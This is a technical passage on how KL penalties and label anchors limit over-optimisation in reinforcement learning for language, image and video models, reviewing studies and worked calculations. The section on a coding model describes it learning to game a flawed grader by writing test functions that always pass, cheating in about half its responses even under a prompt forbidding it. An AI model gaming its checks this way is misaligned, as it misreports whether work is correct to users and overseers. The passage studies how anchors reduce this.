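Replacing the reference model during training also weakens the anchor, because it then limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves overall. If the policy reaches its optimum and then becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies the probabilities by e^{r/β} again. After k rounds the total factor is e^{kr/β}, the same as one round at β/k. In the example, five rounds at β = 0.5 give the result in the β = 0.1 row.

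### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas treat each input separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. The experiment by Paulus and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Each human summary has the highest possible ROUGE score for its article because it matches itself perfectly. If the policy could handle every article separately, maximising ROUGE alone would reproduce the human summaries word for word, without hurting readability. The fall in readability must therefore come from something the formulas leave out. A likely cause is that the policy has to summarise new articles without knowing their references, and fragments full of likely words can score well against many possible references.

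Shared parameters may also make a label anchor more protective than the formula suggests. On a single input, the label loss lowers the probability of an unlabelled fragment only by raising the probability of the label. Across thousands of articles, learning to give human sentences a high probability may make fragments less likely everywhere. This would fit the good readability of the mixture that Paulus and colleagues trained.

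A network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. If the reward is 1 for valid answers and 0 for others, then as β approaches zero, the ideal policy produces only valid answers, in the same proportions as the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that if the network can't reach this policy, a small β favours narrow policies that repeat a few safe answers. Suppose one reachable policy gives valid answers 99% of the time with a KL of 5 from the base model, and a more varied one does so 95% of the time with a KL of 1. The narrow policy's reward is 0.04 higher and its penalty is 4β larger, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below 0.01.

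Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that under idealised learning, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with training time. In that setting, a run without an anchor that stops at t = 5 has the same policy as a run trained to the optimum with β = 0.2. A short run with a very small β can therefore look safe, and the weakness of the anchor may show only with longer training.

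For outputs with many tokens, the result also depends on how the penalty applies to each token. The model anchor's formula assumes a penalty on the whole output, which penalizes each token for the later divergence it leads to. Zhang and Ba note that GRPO and similar methods penalize each token only for its own divergence. They recommend this per-token penalty for long reasoning with reliable rewards, but the policy it produces need not match the formula.

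A policy can learn from an exploit only after sampling it. If the exploit has a probability of 1% and training draws eight outputs for a prompt, there is a 92% chance that none of them is the exploit. If its probability stayed at one in a million, 100,000 samples would miss it about 90% of the time. Yet at β = 0.02 the formula would give such an exploit more than 99% of the probability. Similarly, a model anchor estimated from samples provides no signal about good outputs that the policy has stopped producing. The label loss does not depend on the policy's samples, so it keeps raising the probability of the human text even after the policy has stopped producing similar text.

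## How much does an anchor help when the rest of the training stays the same?

The formulas show how an anchor could protect quality, but a real network may not behave as they predict. A direct test is to train the same model twice on the same reward, once with the anchor and once without, and compare the results on a measure of quality kept out of training. Paulus and colleagues did this for summarization, using a loss on human-written summaries as the anchor, and found that it kept the model's output readable. Few later experiments isolate the anchor's effect as cleanly, and most anchor the policy to an earlier model instead of to human work.

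### A coding model that could write its own tests

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on LeetCode programming problems. The grader had a known flaw. It gave the full reward if the solution passed the real tests, or if the response defined its own test function and that function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. The researchers tracked accuracy on the real tests and the cheating rate, which is the share of responses that combined a wrong solution with a test function that always passed.

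During training, every problem came with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, which told the model that it was an expert Python programmer. The researchers compared training without an anchor to training with one of two anchors, each with a weight of 0.05. The ordinary model anchor penalised reverse KL from the starting model under this system prompt. Their own anchor also penalised reverse KL, but the current policy wrote responses without the system prompt, and the penalty measured how far its token probabilities on those responses had moved from the starting model's.

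This is a model anchor applied in a different context from the reward, so it doesn't imitate human-written code or need a dataset of good answers. In separate supervised experiments, the researchers used imitation, through either a forward KL penalty or extra training on stored responses, but those responses also came from the starting model.

The table gives accuracy and cheating in per cent. The averages cover the programmer prompt, no system prompt, a generic "helpful assistant" prompt and a prompt that forbade cheating.

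| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Cheating, programmer prompt | Average accuracy | Average cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 38.0 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| No anchor | 45.4 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary model anchor | 40.7 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
| Anchor without the system prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 | 44.2 | under 0.1 |

Without an anchor, the model cheated in 53.6% of responses even when the prompt forbade it. Both anchors almost eliminated the cheating, but the ordinary anchor kept only 0.8 points of the 4.5-point gain in average accuracy, while the other kept all of it. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference between accuracies of 44.0 and 44.2 is not meaningful, but the drop in cheating is far too large to be chance.

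Removing the system prompt may not fully explain the better result. The same weight can constrain the model more in one context than in another, and the comparison includes the ordinary anchor at only one weight. At a lower weight, the ordinary anchor might have kept more of the accuracy gain. With the new anchor, a weight of 0.01 already held cheating to 0.7% or less under the four prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

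An anchor can stop cheating under the programmer prompt even if it never applies there, though the reason is less obvious. Zhao and colleagues argue that much of a model's behaviour is shared across prompts, so anchoring it under one prompt also affects the others. The anchor may also make attempts at cheating too rare for reward training to reinforce.

Their supervised experiments fit this explanation. The training examples demonstrated cheating directly, under the "helpful assistant" prompt. A forward KL anchor without the system prompt cut Qwen3-4B's cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. Under the training prompt, the cheating rate was 74.2% with the anchor and 69.0% without it. The anchor limited how far cheating spread but did not stop the model from learning it from the examples. It might also fail to prevent cheating in reward training if the exploit were easy to find.

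### Anchoring to images and videos

Diffusion models generate images and video by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. To train one on examples, developers add noise to a real image and penalise the model's errors in predicting that noise. Minimising this diffusion loss also minimises a forward KL from the data to the model, as minimising cross-entropy does for text. Adding the diffusion loss to a reward objective therefore creates a label anchor for images.

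Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a method called DDRL on this idea in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*. Their theoretical objective transforms the reward so that the best policy has the same exponential form as under a model anchor, but with the data distribution in place of the reference model. Their implementation omits this transformation, which makes it closer to an ordinary label anchor.

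In one experiment, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained to draw legible text. The reward measured how accurately a text-recognition program could read the words in the image. The anchor used images generated by the starting model, so here too there were no human labels. The reserve metrics were CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and two models of human preference, PickScore and ImageReward. People also compared images side by side. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons that a method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

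| Training | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward | Net votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | not given |
| DanceGRPO (no KL penalty) | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO (reverse KL) | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL (forward KL) | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL gave up about 0.02 of text accuracy, and its reserve metrics barely changed. The other two methods tended to produce simplified images with large captions in the middle. But the anchor may explain only part of the difference, because the three methods also generate and learn from samples differently, and the comparison has no DDRL run without the data term.

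Ye and colleagues ran larger experiments on Cosmos2.5, a video generator, this time anchoring DDRL to real data. One reward, VideoAlign, averaged scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. After 256 training iterations of the 2-billion-parameter version, people preferred the starting model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. DDRL's videos won 32% of comparisons with the starting model's and lost 16%. DanceGRPO had the highest average reward, but its score for matching the prompt fell by 16% on videos generated from text.

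Strengthening the reverse KL penalty to β = 0.1 stabilised the measured KL, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos later in training. Ye and colleagues attribute this to measuring the penalty on the policy's own samples. As the policy moves towards unusual videos, the reference model's predictions become a poor guide because it had little training on such videos. The diffusion loss avoids this by using samples from the data.

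For their main comparison, Ye and colleagues stopped all the methods at 128 iterations to reduce the damage in the other two. The results were then less one-sided. With text prompts and the smaller model, the VideoAlign score rose from 0.408 to 0.715 with DanceGRPO and to 0.604 with DDRL. Voters preferred DDRL to DanceGRPO by 10.5 percentage points and to the starting model by 22.9. The full comparison covered eight settings: two model sizes, two rewards, and generation from text or from an image. In seven of them, DDRL's lead over DanceGRPO was smaller than its lead over the starting model. This compares DanceGRPO with the starting model only indirectly, but it suggests that a short run without a KL penalty usually did not make the videos worse overall.

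### One image method with and without its KL penalty

Flow-GRPO is a closer test of a model anchor because its developers trained the same generator, again Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by the same method with and without a KL penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with its own, taking most of the figures from the original Flow-GRPO work. One set of runs used text accuracy as the reward, and the other used GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The reserve metrics were measured on a separate set of prompts and included an aesthetic score.

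| Reward | KL penalty | Proxy reward | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | not applicable | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

Without the penalty, all three reserve metrics fell below their starting values under both rewards. With it, ImageReward and PickScore ended slightly above where they began. Aesthetics still declined, but the penalty prevented about 70% of the loss under each reward. The final proxy reward was the same or 0.01 lower. The penalty may have made training slower, since Zhu and colleagues found with their own method that a stronger KL penalty slowed learning.

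The reserve metrics here are trained models, and the table includes no human ratings or margins of error. The benefit also depends on the set-up. With a KL penalty and the text reward, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 0.95 in this table, but fell from 1.13 to 1.03 in Ye and colleagues' experiment, which used the same method and generator.

Another training choice can matter more than the anchor. Zhu and colleagues also tested a method called AWM with and without classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. With the text reward, ImageReward was −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it, while text accuracy hardly changed (0.97 and 0.96). The 1.60 difference in ImageReward is more than four times the effect of Flow-GRPO's KL penalty on the same metric. If an experiment changes guidance and the anchor together, the effect of guidance could therefore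 be mistaken for an effect of the anchor.

An earlier study has this difficulty. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, built the model anchor into a prediction task. Comparing two images a and b from the same prompt removes Z from the exponential formula for the best policy, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

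PRDP trains the generator until the left side of the equation predicts the right side. In practice, it uses the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps, because the probability of the final image alone is too hard to compute.

Deng and colleagues compared PRDP, which has a KL penalty, with DDPO, an older reinforcement learning method without one, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the reward measured only aesthetics, DDPO came to produce similar images for every prompt, while PRDP's images still matched their prompts. On a separate set of 45 prompts about animals, with a human-preference model as the reward, PRDP did not end up with a lower reward, scoring 0.347 to DDPO's 0.340. But the two methods also use different training algorithms, so the KL penalty may not be what kept PRDP's images on topic.

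### Can a KL penalty raise the reward, or get in the way?

Kim, Kim and Ye (*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, 2026) found that a small KL penalty could coincide with a higher proxy reward. Their method, LeNO, leaves the image generator unchanged and trains a second network to adjust the random noise the generator starts from. The penalty keeps the adjusted noise close to the original noise distribution. They tested four penalty weights, using ImageReward as the proxy reward.

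| β | Gain in ImageReward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 ± 0.104 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.250 ± 0.089 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.143 ± 0.054 | 68% |
| 1.0 | 0.011 | 59% |

No anchored policy can have a higher expected proxy reward than the best unanchored one. If the gain at β = 0.01 is real, the run at β = 0 must have stopped short of its optimum. Kim and colleagues suggest that a small penalty stabilises training by preventing large shifts in the noise. But the ranges for the two weights overlap, so their order could be due to chance. It is much clearer that the gain almost disappears at β = 1.0.

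This sweep measured only the reward used in training, so it does not show whether the penalty protected quality. In other tests, LeNO trained on ImageReward also slightly raised PickScore and an aesthetic score, and the images were as varied as before, but those tests had no run at β = 0 for comparison. The unchanged generator also limits which images any run can produce, which may protect quality even without a KL penalty.

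Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, report a case where the KL penalty seems to be a hindrance. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIPScore as the reward and used the Inception Score to measure variety. Their method has no KL penalty. It initially trains only 5 of the 20 denoising steps and adds the others in stages. It also abandons unpromising images partway through generation and makes several versions of promising ones.

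They also tested a variant with a KL penalty. It was more robust to reward hacking, meaning gains in score without real improvement, but had a worse trade-off between reward and variety than the version without KL. They compared the two at a fixed CLIPScore of 0.38 and at a fixed Inception Score of 1.285. Fixing the reward makes the comparison fairer, since an anchored model can otherwise look better preserved only because training has changed it less.

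Neupane and colleagues designed the gradual schedule to preserve the starting model's variety. iADD therefore replaces one form of restraint with another, so this result doesn't show that training needs no restraint. The best choice may also depend on which quality matters most, since the KL variant did worse on variety but resisted reward hacking better.

Another experiment used a generator of furnished 3D rooms, trained to place a TV stand facing a bed. The reward did not check whether furniture overlapped. At the same level of reward, the collision rate had risen from 53.9% to 63.4% with DDPO and to 59.2% with iADD. The increase was a little under half smaller with iADD, the gentler method.

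### What the protection cost and what nobody measured

The drop in proxy reward is a poor measure of how much an anchor harms real performance. In the coding experiment without an anchor, 45.4% of responses under the programmer prompt were correct and another 49.8% cheated, so about 95% would have earned the full reward from the flawed grader. With Zhao and colleagues' anchor, that figure fell to about 44%, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Flow-GRPO's penalty prevented most of the aesthetic loss and lowered the reward by no more than 0.01. The reward fell much less there because the image model could reach nearly the same score without spoiling its images, whereas the coding model could get most of its extra reward only by cheating.

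These comparisons leave out many qualities. The coding experiment measured correctness and one form of cheating, but not whether the code was readable, secure or fast, or whether the model kept its other abilities. The Flow-GRPO table has no measure of how varied the images for one prompt were. The voters in Ye and colleagues' study gave an overall preference, so a gain in one quality could have offset a decline in another.

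None of the newer experiments measured the readability or factual accuracy of prose. For a summariser, the closest evidence is still the experiment by Paulus and colleagues, which did not measure factual accuracy either.

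## When does an anchor fail to protect quality?

In the coding and image experiments, an anchor prevented most of the measured damage, but anchors do not always work this well. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves overall, and some harmful changes fit within that limit. A tighter limit can block improvement as well as damage. The code may also apply a different penalty from the one intended, or the anchor may hold the policy close to a poor model or poor labels.

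### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A policy can raise its average reward by occasionally producing a hugely overrated output and otherwise behaving as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a KL penalty can prevent this. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. Whether the penalty can work depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare among the reference model's outputs. Rewards are heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, the probability of a reward above t eventually exceeds e^(−at) as t grows.

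Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For every target M and every ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε. Theorem 3 extends this to language models. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, no KL limit, however strict, bounds the average reward.

The proof shifts a little probability to outputs with rewards above t, then lets t grow. Suppose the reference model produces an output with reward t with probability p = 1/t³, and the policy raises this to q = 5/t. The change adds about 5 to the average reward, whatever t is. Its KL is

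$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a light tail, with p = e^(−t).

| Reward t | New probability q | Reward added | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.49 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.072 | 4.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.0095 | 5.00 |

If the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can get the same gain in reward with less and less KL divergence by favoring more extreme outputs, whereas with a light tail the KL never gets close to zero. The normalizing constant Z in the exponential formula for the best policy under a model anchor is also infinite when the reward is heavy-tailed, so the objective has no maximum at any anchor weight β.

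"Catastrophic" here means no benefit at all. The policy in the last row behaves normally 99.95% of the time, so a reader would hardly notice a change even if the extreme output were worthless. Kwa and colleagues show that when true quality is light-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while quality ends up no higher than the starting model's. They add that training won't necessarily find these policies and may find others that improve quality.

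Two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy-tailed rewards. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. On random token strings, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, but it was unclear whether the larger model's were heavy-tailed. An automated search found a string that the larger model scored at 2.24, but Llama would almost never write it (log-probability about −1,340). A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so more extreme ones may exist.

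Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. By Theorem 4, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality. In a variant of one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. As selection becomes stricter, almost all the selected outputs are ordinary ones whose scores are too high, so average quality cannot keep rising.

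A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem. ROUGE cannot exceed 1, so an output that appears 0.05% of the time adds at most 0.0005 to the average score. Clipping other rewards has the same effect, but it discards useful information when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit. Bounded rewards also do not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. The exploit in the three-output example had a reward of only 1, and it still dominated the outputs when the anchor was weak.

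### A penalty that only stops training sooner

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given KL divergence from that point, the gold score was the same as in a run without a penalty. They compare the effect to early stopping.

On the reinforcement learning curve from the earlier example, a penalty that works like early stopping would give a gold score of 1.35 if it held the policy at a distance of 3, and 0.62 if it let the policy settle at 6. An unpenalised run stopped at 3 would also score 1.35. The idealised theory predicts much the same, since training time in that theory plays the role of 1/β.

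The penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same KL but no higher gold scores, so the extra proxy reward did not reflect a real improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and they found that this reduced over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did. In the image experiments with Flow-GRPO, the penalised run had better images at the same GenEval score, which seems to show a larger benefit from the penalty. But the unpenalised run may have reached that score much earlier and then drifted further. A fair test would compare the two runs when each first reached that score.

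A penalty that works like early stopping is still useful if quality rises before it falls. It could not have helped the legal model much, because that model's accuracy was already falling when its measured KL was below 0.01.

### Good answers that disappear

A policy can keep its reverse KL low and still lose many of the reference model's good answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in mathematics in *ARMOR*. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and rewarded correct final answers. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024, competition problems used for validation, peaked around step 140 and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference model and adding a KL penalty.

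With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, only later. With β at 1.0, it held steady but stopped improving.

The reward was accurate, since it checked answers the same way on training and validation problems. The policy had learned behaviour that produced right answers on the training problems but not on new ones. This is closer to overfitting than to exploiting a faulty proxy.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to reverse KL, which penalizes a policy only slightly for dropping a method that the reference model sometimes uses. If the reference solves a problem by two methods equally often and the policy keeps only one, the reverse KL is ln 2, about 0.69. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.07, so a gain of 7 percentage points in training accuracy is enough to offset it. Their measurements fit this explanation. After 100 further steps, a larger β had reduced the reverse KL sharply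 but the forward KL much less.

The direction of the KL may not be the whole explanation. The main runs used GRPO's estimator, whose gradient for each token is that of a forward KL, and runs with a correct reverse KL gradient gave similar results. In both cases, the penalty used only the policy's own samples, so it could not restore a method that the policy had stopped using.

Their remedy, ARMOR, puts such answers back into the training data. For each problem, the policy writes all but one answer in a group, and the reference model supplies the last, which must be correct. The algorithm scores each answer relative to the rest of its group, so a correct reference answer becomes more likely. The researchers excluded wrong reference answers because learning from them drove the policy away from the reference. The added answer works much like a reference label written by a model, but its effect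 also depends on the reward.

ARMOR also loosens the limit on each update. DAPO normally stops encouraging a token once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value before the update. ARMOR applies this limit to a mixture of the policy, with weight α, and the reference model, with weight 1 − α. The ceiling on the policy's probability becomes

$$(1+\epsilon)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

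If ε = 0.2, α = 0.8, and a token has probability 0.01 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference, the ceiling rises from 0.012 to 0.032. The policy can therefore recover a neglected step much faster.

The table shows percentage accuracy at the best checkpoint before ARMOR and after 200 to 240 more steps with it. GPQA tests science reasoning, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

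| Model and algorithm | Mathematics | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 38.3 → 42.5 | 43.9 → 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 49.9 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 | 43.3 → 42.2 |

The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which slightly inflates the mathematics averages, but scores on the other two mathematics tests also rose. Scores on the two general tests fell with QAE, an algorithm that ignores about 80% of its samples. Huang and colleagues suggest that QAE also ignored some of the reference answers.

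The reference answers provided most of the protection. They stabilised training without the looser limit, though accuracy peaked lower. Without the reference answers, the looser limit raised peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 37% to over 40%, but accuracy then fell again.

### A penalty that the code gets wrong

Training software can't add up the KL over every possible output, so it estimates the KL from samples. For a sampled token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Three common estimators are

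$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

The code can use an estimator in two ways. It can subtract the value from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The choice matters because the gradient of an average over the policy's samples has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

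The first part reflects how k changes for a fixed sample, and the second reflects changes in which samples the policy produces. Putting k in the loss gives only the first part, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. k₁, the log ratio described earlier, works only in the reward because its first part averages to zero. Neither part is zero for k₃, so either placement alone gives a biased gradient.

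Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that k₂ in the loss gives the same average gradient as k₁ in the reward if the samples come from the current policy. They also compare this correct gradient with the one GRPO gets by using k₃ in the loss. In the table, positive numbers push a token's probability down and negative numbers push it up.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference | Correct push, log(π/π_ref) | GRPO's push, 1 − π_ref/π |
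|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

The corrective push from GRPO's anchor never exceeds 1, so it is hardly stronger for a token that has become 100 times too likely than for one that has become 10 times too likely. This weakness would help an exploit spread during training. When a token has become much too unlikely, a rare sample of it can cause a very large update, which may destabilise training.

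Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with β = 0.5. With k₁ in the loss, the training curves were almost identical to those without a penalty. Using either k₂ or k₃ in the loss restrained the policy, and k₂ kept it closer to the reference model than k₃ did.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Here k₁ in the loss did more harm. It destabilized some Qwen runs and every Llama run except the one at β = 0.1, probably because a gradient that averages to zero still adds noise. With k₃ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β.

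GRPO's version, k₃ in the loss, was stable, but correcting the gradient improved the results. At β = 0.05, switching from k₃ in the loss to k₁ in the reward gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%, respectively. Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen with each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores both parts of the gradient. These runs also beat k₃ in the loss.

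Part of the gain may come from a change in anchor strength, because the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under different estimators. The experiments rewarded correct answers and measured accuracy, so they do not show how much a correct gradient protects qualities such as readability.

Reusing samples from an earlier policy creates another error. The update must reweight these samples to match the current policy, but Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO-style code usually reweights the reward term and not a KL term in the loss. Subtracting k₁ from the reward avoids this error, because the reweighting then applies to the penalty too.

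### An anchor that is worse than the policy

Even a correctly implemented anchor can do harm if it preserves bad behaviour. Suppose unfaithful summaries have 63% of the label probability for an article, matching the share of unfaithful references in XSUM, and an accurate reward between 0 and 1 gives them all 0. A label anchor preserves at least λ/(1 + λ) of each output's label probability, so the best policy would write unfaithful summaries at least 31.5% of the time at λ = 1, and at least 10.5% at λ = 0.2. A weaker anchor reduces the problem, and removing the unfaithful labels would solve it if someone could identify them.

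A model anchor has the same weakness when the policy has become better than its reference model. Huang and colleagues also tried anchoring their mathematics policy to the original base model instead of the policy's best checkpoint, and performance quickly got worse. He and colleagues found that an old reference can stop an image generator from learning new skills. They trained one to draw between one and nine objects, then tested it on ten. The success rate was 1% before training. After training, it was 28% without a KL penalty, 27% with a penalty of β = 0.01, and 9% with β = 0.04.

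The GARDO method reached 38%. It penalises images whose proxy scores look suspicious. To find them, it calculates the share of the batch that each image beats on the proxy, then subtracts the average share the image beats under two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% on average under the other models has a difference of 65 percentage points, so it is likely to be penalised. GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy when the KL passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest.

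GARDO uses ImageReward and an aesthetic score as its two checking models, so neither is a fully independent measure of its results. PickScore and HPSv3, another model of human preference, were not used in training. The ordinary KL penalty in the table has a weight of 0.01. Runs with the text reward lasted 600 steps, and runs with GenEval, the reward for objects and their arrangement, lasted 2,000.

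| Reward | Training | Proxy reward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | – | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| Text accuracy | No KL penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
| Text accuracy | Ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| GenEval | No KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| GenEval | Ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
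| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept the full gain in proxy reward and avoided most of the damage, but the ordinary penalty scored better on both independent measures. With GenEval, GARDO's images scored below the starting model's. Longer training also weakened the protection. After 1,400 steps with the text reward, GARDO's HPSv3 score had fallen from 9.75 to 9.51. Replacing the reference model weakens the anchor, which may contribute to this decline.

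Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, judge outputs by how closely they resemble the reward model's training data, rather than the reference model's outputs. A learned reward is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, which may differ from what the reference model usually writes. A KL penalty may therefore block good responses that the reward model can score reliably, while allowing others that it can't.

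Their method, BSPO, trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. If a token was not a plausible continuation in that data, BSPO gives it the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning and leaves the values of all other tokens unchanged. Dai and colleagues tested this distinction by comparing the trained and starting policies' responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with a larger gold reward model about which response was better in 75.9% of pairs without implausible tokens, but in only 58.1% of pairs with them.

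They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. With most of the other methods, the gold score eventually fell and the number of implausible tokens rose sharply. With BSPO, that number stayed low and the gold score kept rising. BSPO also avoided over-optimisation at larger KL distances than ordinary KL penalties did. This supports the idea that distance from the starting model does not reliably indicate where the reward can be trusted.

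Under ideal conditions, each round of BSPO training provably improves the policy until it is the best, according to the proxy, of those that use only plausible tokens. If the reward model misjudges responses like those in its training data, for instance by consistently preferring longer ones, BSPO does not correct that error. BSPO would also need adapting to protect a summariser trained on ROUGE, because ROUGE is a fixed formula with no training data to define which summaries it can judge.

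## When is it reasonable to train without an anchor?

If an anchor can block improvement, the simplest remedy is to leave it out, as many developers of reasoning models do. This is most justified in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so the reward is much closer to true quality than ROUGE is to the quality of a summary. A label anchor may also limit the policy to the level of the people who wrote the solutions.

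### A reward that checks the answer

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, removed the KL penalty from GRPO and used no label loss. They reasoned that the penalty suits training on human preferences, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began. They considered it unnecessary for training a model to reason at length, because the model may have to move a long way.

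A strong model anchor can stop the policy from learning hard problems, but a weak one need not. Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to the formula for the best policy under a model anchor, that policy solves the problem only 0.7% of the time with β = 0.5, but about 96% of the time with β = 0.1.

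Yu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. To make the check reliable, they rewrote their 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, one problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. They added that the answer had the form k − m√n and asked for k + m + n instead, which is 19.

Training without an anchor raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from near zero to 50%. DeepSeek's reward-trained version of the same model had reached 47% after twice as many steps. During the run without an anchor, the model also began to check and revise its earlier reasoning, which it had hardly ever done at the start. A strong anchor might have suppressed that change.

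However, these results do not isolate the effect of removing the penalty. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%, and Yu and colleagues report the gains from adding five other changes one at a time. The largest gain, 8 points, came with skipping problems the policy always got right or always got wrong, since these provide no learning signal. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in dropping the penalty, but researchers still disagree about whether to do so. Matrenok and colleagues note that some methods omit it to let the policy change more, while other work finds that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

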